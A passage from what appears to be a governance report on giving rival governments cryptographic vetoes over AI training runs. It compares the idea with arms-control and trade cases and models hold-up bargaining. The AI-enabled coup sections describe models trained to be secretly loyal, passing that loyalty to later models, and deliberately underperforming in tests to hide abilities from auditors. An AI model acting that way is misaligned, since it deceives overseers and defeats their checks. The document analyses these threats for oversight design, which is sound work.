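The limit on warheads became the hardest to check, because satellites cannot replace the lost declarations and on-site counts. The U.S. State Department reported high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024 (*Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, 2025). It thought Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have gone slightly over at times, so it could not certify Russia's compliance. It acknowledged that inspections would not have removed all doubt. Russia lost the same kinds of information about American forces.

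The suspension did not get Russia what it had asked for. The Biden administration said the war did not excuse Russia from the treaty, and it kept arming Ukraine. The United States could manage without the inspections for a while, and it made Russia share the loss by withholding its own data.

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits, without verification, for a year after it expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Trump wanted a new treaty, and his officials wanted to address Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. China refused to take part. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister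 said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, but promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. No negotiations on limits had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). By then, Russia had asked for changes in US policy on Ukraine and for Britain and France to take part, while the United States wanted China included. Each condition added a dispute or a government that New START had left out.

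### China's rare-earth licenses

China had more success using export licenses as leverage. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began licensing exports of seven of these metals case by case. In October it announced controls on five more and on some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Foreign factories with no other supplier now needed Beijing's approval to keep working.

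The licenses soon became part of wider bargaining. In July 2025, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again was part of a deal over magnets. Trump and Xi reached a broader truce that autumn. Beijing suspended the October controls for a year. Washington halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Both governments were trading several things at once, so it is impossible to say exactly how much the rare earths contributed to the American concessions.

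Beijing has eased the controls without giving them up. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it by only two months, to January 10, 2027, while it negotiated a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Later that month it allowed Americans to buy gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, for another two months. It kept its ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exporters also still need licenses for the first seven metals Beijing restricted.

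These short extensions keep American factories supplied, but the US government faces another deadline every few months. AI chips with operating licenses that expired every month would create the same recurring deadlines, with data centers depending on renewals as magnet buyers do now.

Russia and China got different results partly because of what they withheld. The United States wanted Russian missile data but could keep its own missiles ready without it, while American manufacturers could not quickly replace Chinese metals. A training run that needs Beijing's signature is closer to the metals case, because the American company could not get that signature from anyone else.

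### How an investment becomes a weakness

The term hold-up comes from economists who study contracts. Suppose a company can spend $60 million on a power station that burns coal from only one mine. At the agreed coal price, the station would bring in $100 million more than it costs to run. Once the company has built it, the mine's owner threatens to stop deliveries unless the company pays more. The $60 million is gone either way, so the company would rather give up part of the $100 million than lose all of it. If the two sides split the $100 million equally, the company gets $50 million and loses $10 million on the whole project, so a company that expects this will not build the station.

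A long fixed-price contract helps if a court will enforce it, though no contract can cover every event. The company could also buy the mine. No court can force either of two rival governments to sign, and neither government can buy the other. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would come closest to a merger, but only for one project.

Before a veto takes effect, either country can leave the agreement and lose little. Once a country's companies have filled their data centers with locked chips, those companies need the other country's signature to earn back what they spent.

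In this example, which uses invented numbers, countries A and B each hold one key. During a trade dispute, B stops signing A's training runs and A stops signing B's. A loses 100 a week from the freeze and B loses 30, because A has more computing power in use. B offers to end the freeze in return for a concession, such as a lower tariff, from which A would lose *t* a week and B would gain the same amount.

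If they agree, A is better off than in the freeze by 100 − *t*, and B by 30 + *t*. Equal bargaining means that they gain the same amount:

100 − *t* = 30 + *t*, so *t* = 35.

A gives B a concession worth 35 a week to get back what it had before the dispute. In general, if the freeze makes A lose *a* and B lose *b*, the concession is (*a* − *b*)/2, which is zero when both lose equally.

Both sides hold the same veto in this example, but A is more exposed because it has more to lose. At present, A would be the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The imbalance would be worse if B benefited from the freeze, perhaps by using the time to study A's existing models and catch up. If the freeze were worth 10 a week to B, the concession would rise to 55.

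Real governments do not always meet halfway. The United States refused Russia's demands over Ukraine, and a government may accept a damaging freeze to discourage the next demand. Computing power is also only a rough guide to how much a freeze would hurt each side. A country with fewer chips might depend on them more, or its leaders might be less able to ignore angry companies.

The fear of hold-up could weaken a veto even if nobody made a demand. A would have reason to buy fewer locked chips. It might also keep a reserve of unlocked chips or look for ways to break the locks, and either would make B trust the agreement less.

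### What the remedies give up

Governments could promise not to use the veto for other purposes. Aarne and Petrie want any such agreement to deal only with real threats to international security, and suggest that countries write protections against abuse into their laws or even their constitutions. New START shows the limits of a legal promise. The United States told Russia in March 2023 that its suspension of the treaty was legally invalid, and Russia did not resume inspections. Stronger remedies would have to change how the veto works, and each would make it less useful against a dangerous training run.

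Under automatic renewal, chips would keep working unless a keyholder objected, so a government could not win concessions merely by failing to answer. But a data center's owner could keep the objection from reaching the chips, which is why flexHEG licenses expire. A training run could also continue because the other government was too distracted or divided to object in time.

The agreement could approve a run by default unless the other government gave a reason to refuse it. Beijing might have 30 days to explain why a proposed American run was dangerous, and if it did not, the chips would accept Washington's signature alone. A government can always find a reason, as Putin did, so someone would have to set a standard of proof. A high standard would prevent vetoes in the cases where they are most useful. In the earlier comparison with sabotage, a refusal was worthwhile whenever the chance of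 disaster exceeded 1%. If Beijing had to show that disaster was more likely than not, a run with a 20% chance of causing one would go ahead. Beijing's best evidence might also come from spies it could not reveal.

**Arbitration.** A neutral panel could decide whether a refusal was justified and, if not, sign in the keyholder's place. As with a third approver, neither country would then have a veto of its own. The panel would also need to see the secrets on which the dispute depended. If the freeze in the example continued for ten weeks while the panel deliberated, it would cost A 1,000 and B 300, so under equal bargaining A would pay 350 to settle on the first day, even if it was certain to win. Letting the run continue during the case would remove that pressure, but a run of a few months might be nearly finished before the panel ruled. New START's commission was a place to negotiate, not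 a court, and Russia disabled it by refusing to meet.

If the veto covered only the very largest training runs, a freeze would cause smaller losses. If both countries' losses fell to a fifth, the concession in the example would fall from 35 to 7. But developers could then train a larger number of dangerous models below the threshold, outside the agreement.

Exempting deployed systems from the veto would let finished models run without the other country's approval, which would protect most of the income from AI. This is probably the best trade-off if the veto is meant to slow the arrival of new models. But a country could use its exempt chips for AI research while its rival was refusing to approve a training run.

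In the example, A retaliates against B's refusal to sign by refusing too. If A kept signing, B would lose nothing from the freeze, and the concession would be 50 a week instead of 35. Retaliation therefore helps A, though not enough to make the two countries equal. It would also punish honest refusals, so Beijing might sign despite good evidence that an American model was dangerous, to protect its own companies' training runs. And retaliation does not always restore cooperation. American officials offered to reverse their measures against Russia, but the two countries never resumed inspections.

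Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", under which the rules on the chips could only become more permissive. The simplest version would let old rules stay in force indefinitely, so no government could shut down its rival's chips by rejecting an update. But then the governments could not tighten the rules if they discovered a new danger. A ban on future rules that favored one country would be more precise, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that engineers could define it well enough for a chip to apply.

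All these remedies are limited because a withheld signature has the same effect on a chip whether the keyholder fears a catastrophe or wants a lower tariff. Governments could combine several of them, for example by exempting deployed systems and giving a panel two weeks to rule on each refusal. That would reduce the gains from extortion but leave less time to investigate a real danger.

### Leverage for the weaker side

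Some designers want the weaker country to have this leverage. Aarne and Petrie value the veto mainly as a way for a lagging state to bargain for a slower pace or shared technology. They expect such a state to bargain early, while it still has military and economic strength.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the leader could charge a reasonable market price for access to its models. It could send the models to locked chips in the other country, and could not take them back later. The chips would run the models privately but prevent anyone from copying them or removing their safeguards. Aarne and Petrie think sharing or vetoes might eventually grow into a single international project.

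On this view, the 35 a week in the example is compensation that A pays B for consenting to a race that B is losing. A might accept the price if the alternative were sabotage of its data centers. B would have a reason to keep signing, since the payments would stop if it broke the agreement.

This argument is persuasive for concessions that reduce the danger from AI, such as a slower pace or shared safety tests. It is weaker for concessions on tariffs or Ukraine, which would leave the AI projects as dangerous as before. Many demands would fall between the two. If Beijing offered to approve American training runs in return for an end to American chip export controls, it could say it was asking for a fair share of the technology, while Washington could call the offer hold-up. The bargain over magnets and the H20 suggests that the two governments would mix AI with trade from the start.

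## Whether a rival would stop a domestic power grab: Moscow in 1991 and Washington in 2020–21

A government that uses its key as leverage is pursuing its own interests, but to stop an AI-enabled power grab, it would have to use the key to protect another country's government from that country's own leaders or companies. The hope is that plotters who had captured every American office could not dismiss an official in Beijing.

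### How a few people could seize a country

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how such a power grab might happen. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, but AI systems that surpassed human experts could replace them, so a plotter would no longer have to win them over.

A head of state might insist that military robots obey him personally, as commander-in-chief. A company executive might train a model to be secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass its loyalty on to later models it helped build, including some the army would use. A small group might keep the most capable models to itself and use them to hack military systems or build weapons in automated factories. The plotters would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. An elected leader could also use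 AI to take power gradually, by winning elections, finding legal loopholes and prosecuting opponents until no court or legislature could stop him.

Forethought does want other countries to have some influence. Its model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on the atomic bomb. Forethought recommends that allied nations help oversee any single national AI project, and that foreign governments get access to some advanced AI. These partners are allies or unspecified governments, and Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. The case for giving a rival a veto rests more on Sastry and colleagues' general argument for shared control.

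### A warning to Gorbachev

The United States once tried to prevent a coup in the Soviet Union. In June 1991, the mayor of Moscow, Gavriil Popov, visited the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, in a room that Matlock assumed was bugged. While they chatted about city politics, Popov wrote on a slip of paper that a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could come at any time. He then wrote down the names of the head of the KGB (the Soviet secret police), the defense minister, the prime minister and the chairman of parliament. He wanted the Americans to warn Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was in Washington.

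Matlock told the story in Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011). Yeltsin advised warning Gorbachev. Matlock did so but left out the names. He could not confirm them, and an American ambassador who accused the Soviet president's closest colleagues of treason would have seemed to be stirring up trouble. Gorbachev laughed about naive Americans, then thanked President George H. W. Bush and said he had things under control.

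Gorbachev had apparently misunderstood. That week the prime minister had asked parliament for some of the president's powers, and Gorbachev got parliament to reject the request the day after Matlock's visit. Matlock believes Gorbachev thought the request was the danger and that he had dealt with it.

That same day, Bush called Gorbachev and let slip that the warning had come from Popov. The KGB maintained the phone line, and its chief was on Popov's list. In 2011, Gorbachev confirmed that Bush had mentioned Popov, according to AFP. Popov later wondered whether the mistake had helped by forcing the KGB chief to stop his preparations, which might explain why the coup was so badly organized.

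Washington wanted Gorbachev to stay in power. Declassified records described by the National Security Archive (2016) show that American policy throughout 1991 was to support him and keep the Soviet Union together. Officials feared a bloody breakup, which one of them called "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons". Warning Gorbachev served that aim and required almost nothing of the United States.

### The coup in August

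The plotters acted on August 19, the day before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics more power. They held him at his holiday home in Crimea and announced that he was ill and that they were taking over. Yeltsin led the resistance from the Russian parliament building. Matlock said in RFE/RL's *Russia* (2006) that most people watching from abroad thought the coup had succeeded.

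Bush still wanted Gorbachev back. On August 20 he told reporters that he and Yeltsin agreed Gorbachev was still the constitutional leader (Michigan State University Libraries, *George Bush, in a press conference in Washington*, 1991). Yeltsin kept Bush informed by telephone, saying in one call that one plotter was backtracking and another had taken to his bed with a "diplomatic sickness" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). By that night Gorbachev was safely back in Moscow (The White House, *Telcon with Boris Yeltsin, President of the Russian Republic, USSR*, 1991).

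The United States may also have given Yeltsin secret intelligence. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had decrypted conversations between the KGB chief and the defense minister, and that Bush ordered the agency to share them with Yeltsin. According to The Independent, the NSA objected strongly, because sharing them would reveal to Moscow that Americans could read its most secure communications. Hersh's account remains contested. *Night of the Living Coup*, a heavily censored official NSA history, confirms only that the agency saw a chance of a coup that summer. If Hersh was right, Bush gave up a valuable secret to help Yeltsin defend Gorbachev.

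American support may have encouraged the resistance, but Soviet soldiers did more to decide the outcome. Key army units disobeyed orders and sided with the resistance, as Savranskaya explains in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (2011). One general told Yeltsin that he had been ordered to attack him but would protect him instead. In an AI-enabled coup, machines might have replaced the soldiers who could refuse, so a foreign government would have to do far more than Bush did to stop it. Even in 1991, the United States did not get what it wanted, because the failed coup hastened the Soviet breakup.

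### Beijing's fears in 2020 and 2021

When American politics became unstable in 2020, Chinese officials worried mainly about their own safety. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, described the events in a memo to Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. By his account, Chinese scholars feared in August that the Trump administration would provoke a conflict with China to win the November election, Chinese state media speculated in September about an "October Surprise", and by October 21 foreign media were reporting that all five of China's regional military commands were on high alert.

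Defense Secretary Mark Esper told Milley to contact his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. They spoke on October 30 and again on January 8, 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his defeat. The Chinese military had asked for the second call on December 31, so the riot did not prompt it. Milley told Congress that he knew Trump was not planning to attack China and that it was his job to reassure the Chinese, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. Army Gen. Milley defends calls to Chinese* (2021). By January 30, reports indicated that Chinese forces were lowering their readiness.

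The fears in Milley's memo are about an American attack, not the survival of American democracy. A Chinese keyholder in the same position might well have refused to sign any American training run until the crisis was over. That could stop a plotter, but it would also block the lawful government's training runs, and Washington might see the refusal as hostile. Misunderstandings would be slow to clear up. Milley wrote that arranging a call with Li took days if not weeks.

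Milley's calls also damaged him at home. *Peril*, by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, described them as secret and claimed that he had promised to warn China before any attack (DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military*). Milley testified that he had coordinated both calls with the defense secretaries' staffs (Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* (2021)). Senator Marco Rubio called for his dismissal and accused him of working to undermine the president (Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*). An American who told Beijing that a training run was part of a coup could expect worse, so Beijing might never receive the kind of warning that Popov gave Matlock.

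### How great powers usually intervene

The political scientist Dov Levin has counted how often great powers intervene in foreign elections, which he defines as attempting to determine the result (Levin 2016, *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*). The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia made 117 such attempts between 1946 and 2000, or about one in every nine competitive national elections for executive office (Levin 2017, *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, Oxford University Press). Levin told WLRN in 2016 that Moscow was responsible for 36 of them, which leaves 81 for Washington. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extended the count to 2014 and searched the earlier years again. It found 37.4% more cases, which would make about 160.

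Great powers clearly meddle often, and a keyholder would usually have a favorite. But Levin counted only attempts to help or hurt a particular side, so his data cannot show how often a foreign power defended fair elections regardless of who won. He also left out covert coups, such as those the United States backed in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

Researchers know less about how often rivals try to stop coups. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* records whether foreign governments were involved in a coup but not which ones. In *International conspiracies*, a doctoral thesis based on declassified American records, Bennett argues that a foreign government can support a coup only if it finds willing conspirators inside the country. It can then improve their chances by changing what other people expect to happen. Stopping a coup may work similarly. A Chinese refusal could help by persuading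 American officers and judges that the plot would fail, but only if some of them were ready to resist.

Foreign reactions can also matter after a coup. In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) found tentative evidence that other states' reactions had the strongest effect on a new regime's survival during the Cold War, and that international organizations mattered most afterward. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* argues that support from democracies gives coup leaders a reason to hold elections, while leaders who face condemnation tend to become more authoritarian to survive. China could condemn an American coup leader, but since it is not a democracy, it could hardly offer the kind of support that encourages elections.

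A Chinese veto would stop an American power grab only if it covered something the plotters needed and Beijing noticed the plot, could tell it from lawful government, and wanted to stop it.

### Noticing the plot

Washington learned of the 1991 plot because Popov knew about it and trusted the ambassador. Other warnings were less useful. CIA analysts were pessimistic about Gorbachev's prospects, but Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, recalled no warning precise enough to act on. He thought any such warnings had been "lost in the fog" of daily information, according to The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated*.

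An AI-enabled plot might have no informant like Popov, because AI systems could do the work of the engineers who would otherwise have found out. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly in tests to hide its abilities. Forethought recommends that auditors examine a model's inner workings and training data, and ideally the code used to train it. American companies would be extremely reluctant to show these to China. Even with full access, auditors might miss a hidden loyalty if their own AI was weaker than the company's, as China's probably would be.

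### Telling a grab from lawful government

The Soviet prime minister asked parliament for the president's powers, and Gorbachev did not see the larger plot behind the request, even though he knew Soviet politics far better than any foreigner. Beijing would have to make a similar judgment about the United States.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state puts all frontier AI under a new agency, citing national security. AI helps his party win landslide victories. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Each step has a plausible legal justification until he dissolves the legislature, and by then any training run he needed might be finished. If he had blamed China for the cyberattack, a Chinese refusal to sign would seem to prove him right.

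After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be president and give the American keyholder opposite instructions. Beijing would then have to decide whose request to answer, which would amount to choosing a side.

### Wanting to stop it

China would have a strong reason to stop some American plotters. Forethought warns that a coup in the country leading in AI could let the plotters take control of the rest of the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also raises the possibility of almost all global power passing to one country, one company or even one person.

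But a training run that could give the United States this much power would threaten China even if a lawful president had ordered it, so Beijing would want to refuse the run whether or not it suspected a coup. The veto would therefore protect Americans better against plotters who needed such a run than against someone who wanted only to rule the United States.

Beijing might even prefer the plotter, perhaps because he planned to abandon Taiwan or seemed likely to ruin American alliances. It could also sell him its signature, a form of hold-up in which he would pay with his country's interests. Suppose Beijing sees a probability *p* that a run is part of a power grab. A successful grab would cost China *D*, refusing the run would cost it *c*, and the plotter offers a bribe worth *B*. If a refusal would prevent the grab, it is worthwhile only when

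*pD* > *c* + *B*.

The earlier comparison with sabotage used invented values of 100 for *D* and 1 for *c*. With those values and no bribe, Beijing should refuse once the chance of a grab reaches 1%. A bribe worth 30 raises that threshold to 31%. If Beijing expects to gain from the grab, *D* is negative and Beijing has no reason to refuse, even without a bribe.

Beijing would have reason to distrust promises from someone about to become much more powerful, so it would want concessions in advance. A company executive might have little to offer before he took power, but a sitting president could lift export controls on AI chips the same day. The president is also best placed to control the American key.

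### Blocking what the plotters need

A veto that covers only frontier training would leave several routes open.

| Route to power | What the plotters need | What a veto on frontier training could do |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one leader | Control over how the army adapts and instructs its models | Little, if an existing model is capable enough |
| Secret loyalty | A chance to tamper with a model during or after training | Block a large run, but not small later changes |
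| Hacking military systems | Exclusive use of a very capable model | Prevent its training, but not its use once trained |
| Secret weapons production | Capable models, robots and factories | Delay the plot if it needs better models |
| Gradual removal of legal checks | AI for surveillance, persuasion and legal work | Little, if existing models can do the work |

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model and begin using it to gain power. If Beijing had already approved the training run, its veto could not stop them. Forethought expects AI-enabled coups to require systems far more capable than those of early 2025, so a veto would help most if it took effect before companies trained such systems.

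A broad veto over the chips would cover existing models too, but it would also shut down the AI systems that the plotters' opponents were using. If the plotters already controlled the government, they could send engineers to break the locks and soldiers to keep inspectors out.

### Gaining support by defying Beijing

A plotter might welcome a Chinese refusal. He could tell Americans that a foreign dictatorship was holding back their economy and defenses, then demand emergency powers to remove the locks. Anyone who wanted to keep the locks would seem to be siding with China.

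American officials worried about a similar effect in 1991. Matlock told RFE/RL that they avoided predicting a coup even in intelligence reports, because a leak would have made the situation worse. The Independent expected Hersh's report to help Yeltsin's opponents argue that he owed his power to the Americans. Beijing could avoid some of this by giving a technical reason for its refusal, but then American judges and officers would learn nothing about the plot.

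Americans might benefit more from the request for China's signature than from China's answer. Forethought wants companies to share information about their AI projects with legislators from all major parties. If an agreement required a company to send Congress every request it sent to Beijing, a president could not get a large run approved without Congress finding out. China would only have to reject any request that lacked proof that Congress had received it, which it could do without judging American politics, and Congress would have time to act. This would not help if the president's party controlled Congress and supported him, or if he needed only existing models.

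Allied keyholders might care more than China about American democracy. Britain or Canada would probably be less willing to welcome an American dictator who weakened the alliance, but a president could put more pressure on them because they depend on American protection.

### An American key over China

Power in China is already concentrated in the Communist Party and its leader, so an American keyholder would first have to decide what counted as a power grab. Forethought thinks AI could help someone seize power in an autocracy as well as a democracy, but its detailed remedies are for democracies.

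The greater danger may be that a leader who already holds power stops needing anyone's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government cannot antagonize its police and soldiers too much, because they might overthrow it or refuse its orders. Protests also put pressure on rulers. AI could weaken both limits by replacing many police and soldiers and by predicting unrest before it spreads. A Chinese leader could make these changes through official decisions, and Washington might see nothing that looked like a coup.

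A plot inside the party would also be hard to notice. China has no opposition parties or independent press to raise the alarm, and an official who warned the American embassy would take a risk at least as great as Popov's.

Washington might not want to stop the plotters even if it knew about them. In 1991 it supported a Communist leader because it feared chaos in a country with nuclear weapons, and it might support a Chinese leader for the same reason. It might also welcome a rebel faction that promised better relations. Either way, it would decide based on what suited the United States, and the Chinese public would have no say.

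A veto on new training would do little to stop surveillance that used existing models. It could delay more capable systems, but China's leader could blame shortages and slow growth on American interference. He would also have to approve the agreement, and if Washington presented its veto as protection against Chinese power grabs, he would have good reason to see it as a plan to weaken or replace him. He might more readily accept the veto as a way to keep the two countries' AI programs level.

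## When a leading power gains from a mutual limit: the 1922 naval treaty and a 2025 model

An agreement that keeps two rivals level requires the leader to give up more, and in AI the leader is the United States. A century ago, the United States proposed limits on battleships and battle cruisers, the most heavily armed warships of the time, even though it could have built them faster than any rival. The resulting Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped these capital ships for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy.

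### Thirty American ships

In 1916 the United States adopted a program to build sixteen capital ships. When the conference opened in Washington on November 12, 1921, the country had finished one of them and spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by offering to scrap all fifteen, although some were more than 80% complete, according to Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He also offered to scrap fifteen older battleships, which brought the American total to 845,740 tons, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. He asked Britain to scrap 583,375 tons and Japan 448,928.

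The American advantage was in money and shipyards. Hughes's plan would at first have left Britain with 22 capital ships and the United States with 18, so he was giving up a lead that his country was still building. The United States already leads in AI, so it would have more to give up under a mutual veto.

The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) gives the final terms. The long-term caps were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three caps are in the ratio 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, no country could start a new capital ship for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons. Bargaining had changed Hughes's plan slightly. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship he had wanted it to scrap. The United States finished two of its fifteen ships, and Britain was allowed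 to build two.

### Why the richest country wanted a limit

President Warren Harding had called for a big navy, but Congress was turning against the cost. Senator William Borah proposed a conference with Britain and Japan to cut naval spending, and Congress backed him overwhelmingly. John Maurer of the US Naval War College describes Harding's calculation in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* (The National Interest). If the other countries accepted limits, Harding would satisfy the public. If they refused, he could blame them and push the naval building program through Congress.

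Britain and Japan had their own financial reasons to accept the treaty. The British economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George feared that the United States might respond to a naval race by demanding harsh terms for repaying Britain's war debt. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and made up almost a third of all government spending.

The United States had the strongest economy, but Harding could not be sure that Congress would pay for a naval race. The United States therefore gave up less by accepting limits than its shipbuilding capacity alone would suggest. American AI companies, by contrast, pay for most of their own data centers, so Congress could not slow them just by refusing to spend money.

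### The Japanese instructions

Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, and American naval planners insisted on 60%. On November 28, Tokyo told its delegation in a coded telegram that it could accept 60% if pressed. A secret American office under the codebreaker Herbert Yardley had read the telegram by December 2. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, which warns that its story may be only 80% true.

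The difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest ships the treaty allowed. But Tokyo had already decided it could accept 60%, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to attack Japan early in a war. Maurer writes that Hughes gave up little by agreeing to this, because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. The decoded telegram probably got the United States better terms, but it does not explain why Japan wanted a treaty.

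### A cap that others could check

Each country had to tell the others when it authorized, began and finished a replacement ship, and how large the ship was. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Battleships took years to build in large shipyards, so a government could compare these reports with what its own observers saw.

No country had a veto over another's ships. Japan could build without American permission as long as it stayed within its cap and the replacement schedule. A country that felt less secure could call a conference, but changing the caps required mutual agreement. A country at war could suspend most of its obligations if it judged that the war affected its naval defense.

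Hughes had wanted to cap the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the treaty did not. It only limited warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons each, with guns of up to 8 inches. The naval powers then raced to build cruisers and had to negotiate again in 1927 and 1930. A compute threshold could similarly lead developers to put their effort into training runs just below it.

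Hughes did not propose any limit on naval aircraft, because a country could easily adapt commercial ones. The treaty limited battleships, which were the easiest weapons to count, but aircraft proved more dangerous to the American battleships when Japanese planes attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

### Two years' notice

The treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and then continue unless a country gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan rejected the system of ratios and had asked the other powers to end the treaty jointly. Japan gave notice alone because they refused.

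Secretary of State Cordell Hull accepted that any country could decline to renew the treaty. In his *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934), he argued that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal navies. Many Japanese naval leaders saw Japan's lower ratio as an obstacle to the larger fleet they wanted. In February 1936, rebellious soldiers killed Finance Minister Takahashi Korekiyo, who opposed large increases in military spending. Japan then built the *Yamato* class, the most powerful battleships in the world, and hid the details of their guns and armor from foreign intelligence.

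The 1922 treaty stopped the race in capital ships for more than a decade. A country had to give two years' notice before leaving, which was a useful warning because a battleship took longer than that to build. The same notice would be much less useful in AI, where the leader is only months ahead, though locked chips could delay a country that wanted to leave.

### When keeping an agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rivals would keep an AI agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a country, winning an AI race is worth *U*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *r*. If it does not, the country that broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*.

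The expected value of breaking the agreement is the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of then winning. Neither country gains by cheating if

*U* × (1 − *r*) × *p* < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, *U* is 1.5 and *r* is 10%. Since 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, keeping the agreement is better than cheating only if *p* is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. They round this to 75% in their main text, but at 75% cheating is already very slightly better.

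Aarne and Petrie reached the 10% by doubling a figure from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They doubled it because they expected an uncontrolled race to be more dangerous and also counted lesser disasters, such as a war between great powers. Their choice of 1.5 for *U* is more of a guess. A government that valued each additional gain in territory and resources equally might value victory at 2 to 10 times as much as the present balance, while one that was content with what it had might put it near 1.

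Their report misstates one threshold. It says that when *r* is above 1/*U*, the agreement is stable whatever the value of *p*. To find the correct threshold, suppose that a cheater is certain to win the race if nobody suffers a catastrophe, so *p* is 1. Cheating is then worth *U*(1 − *r*), which is below 1 only when

*r* > 1 − 1/*U*.

The two thresholds are the same when *U* is 2. If *U* is 1.5, the report's formula gives a threshold of 67% instead of the correct 33%. The mistake matters more at high values of *U*, where the formula sets the threshold too low. If victory is worth 4, it gives 25% instead of 75%. At a 30% risk, such a country would gain by cheating whenever its chance of winning was above 36%. The error does not affect the 0.74 in the example because that figure comes from the correct inequality.

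Even when the agreement is stable, an unrestrained race may be stable too. With equal chances of winning, each country would get 0.675 from a race, less than the 1 it would get from an agreement. But a country that held back while its rival raced would do worse still, so neither would want to stop alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that imperfect verification could be enough to get both countries to cooperate, because cooperation would leave both much better off than a race.

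### A leader with an 80% chance of winning

The same inequality shows whether each country would enter an agreement when one rival is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning if the race avoids catastrophe. With *U* at 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the leader expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, and the laggard expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. An agreement is worth 1 to each, so the laggard wants to join and the leader narrowly prefers to stay out.

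Aarne and Petrie write that a country with an 80% chance of winning might still join under plausible assumptions. That is true, but the values in their example are not enough to make it join. The leader joins only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/(*Up*), where *U* is the value of winning and *p* is the chance of winning. This threshold is about 17% in their example and rises to 37.5% if winning is worth 2.

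| Leader's chance of winning | Risk needed if winning is worth 1.5 | If worth 2 | If worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 17% | 58% |
| 80% | 17% | 37.5% | 69% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% | 72% |

Whether a leading government will accept a mutual limit depends as much on the value it puts on winning as on the size of its lead. A government that is almost sure to win but would gain little from it needs less persuading than one with a small lead that expects winning to let it dominate the world.

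These figures are for an agreement that treats both countries equally. Aarne and Petrie note that the laggard could instead offer the leader concessions. In the example, the leader needs at least 0.08 more to join and the laggard would gain 0.73 from an agreement, so any concession worth between those amounts would leave both better off.

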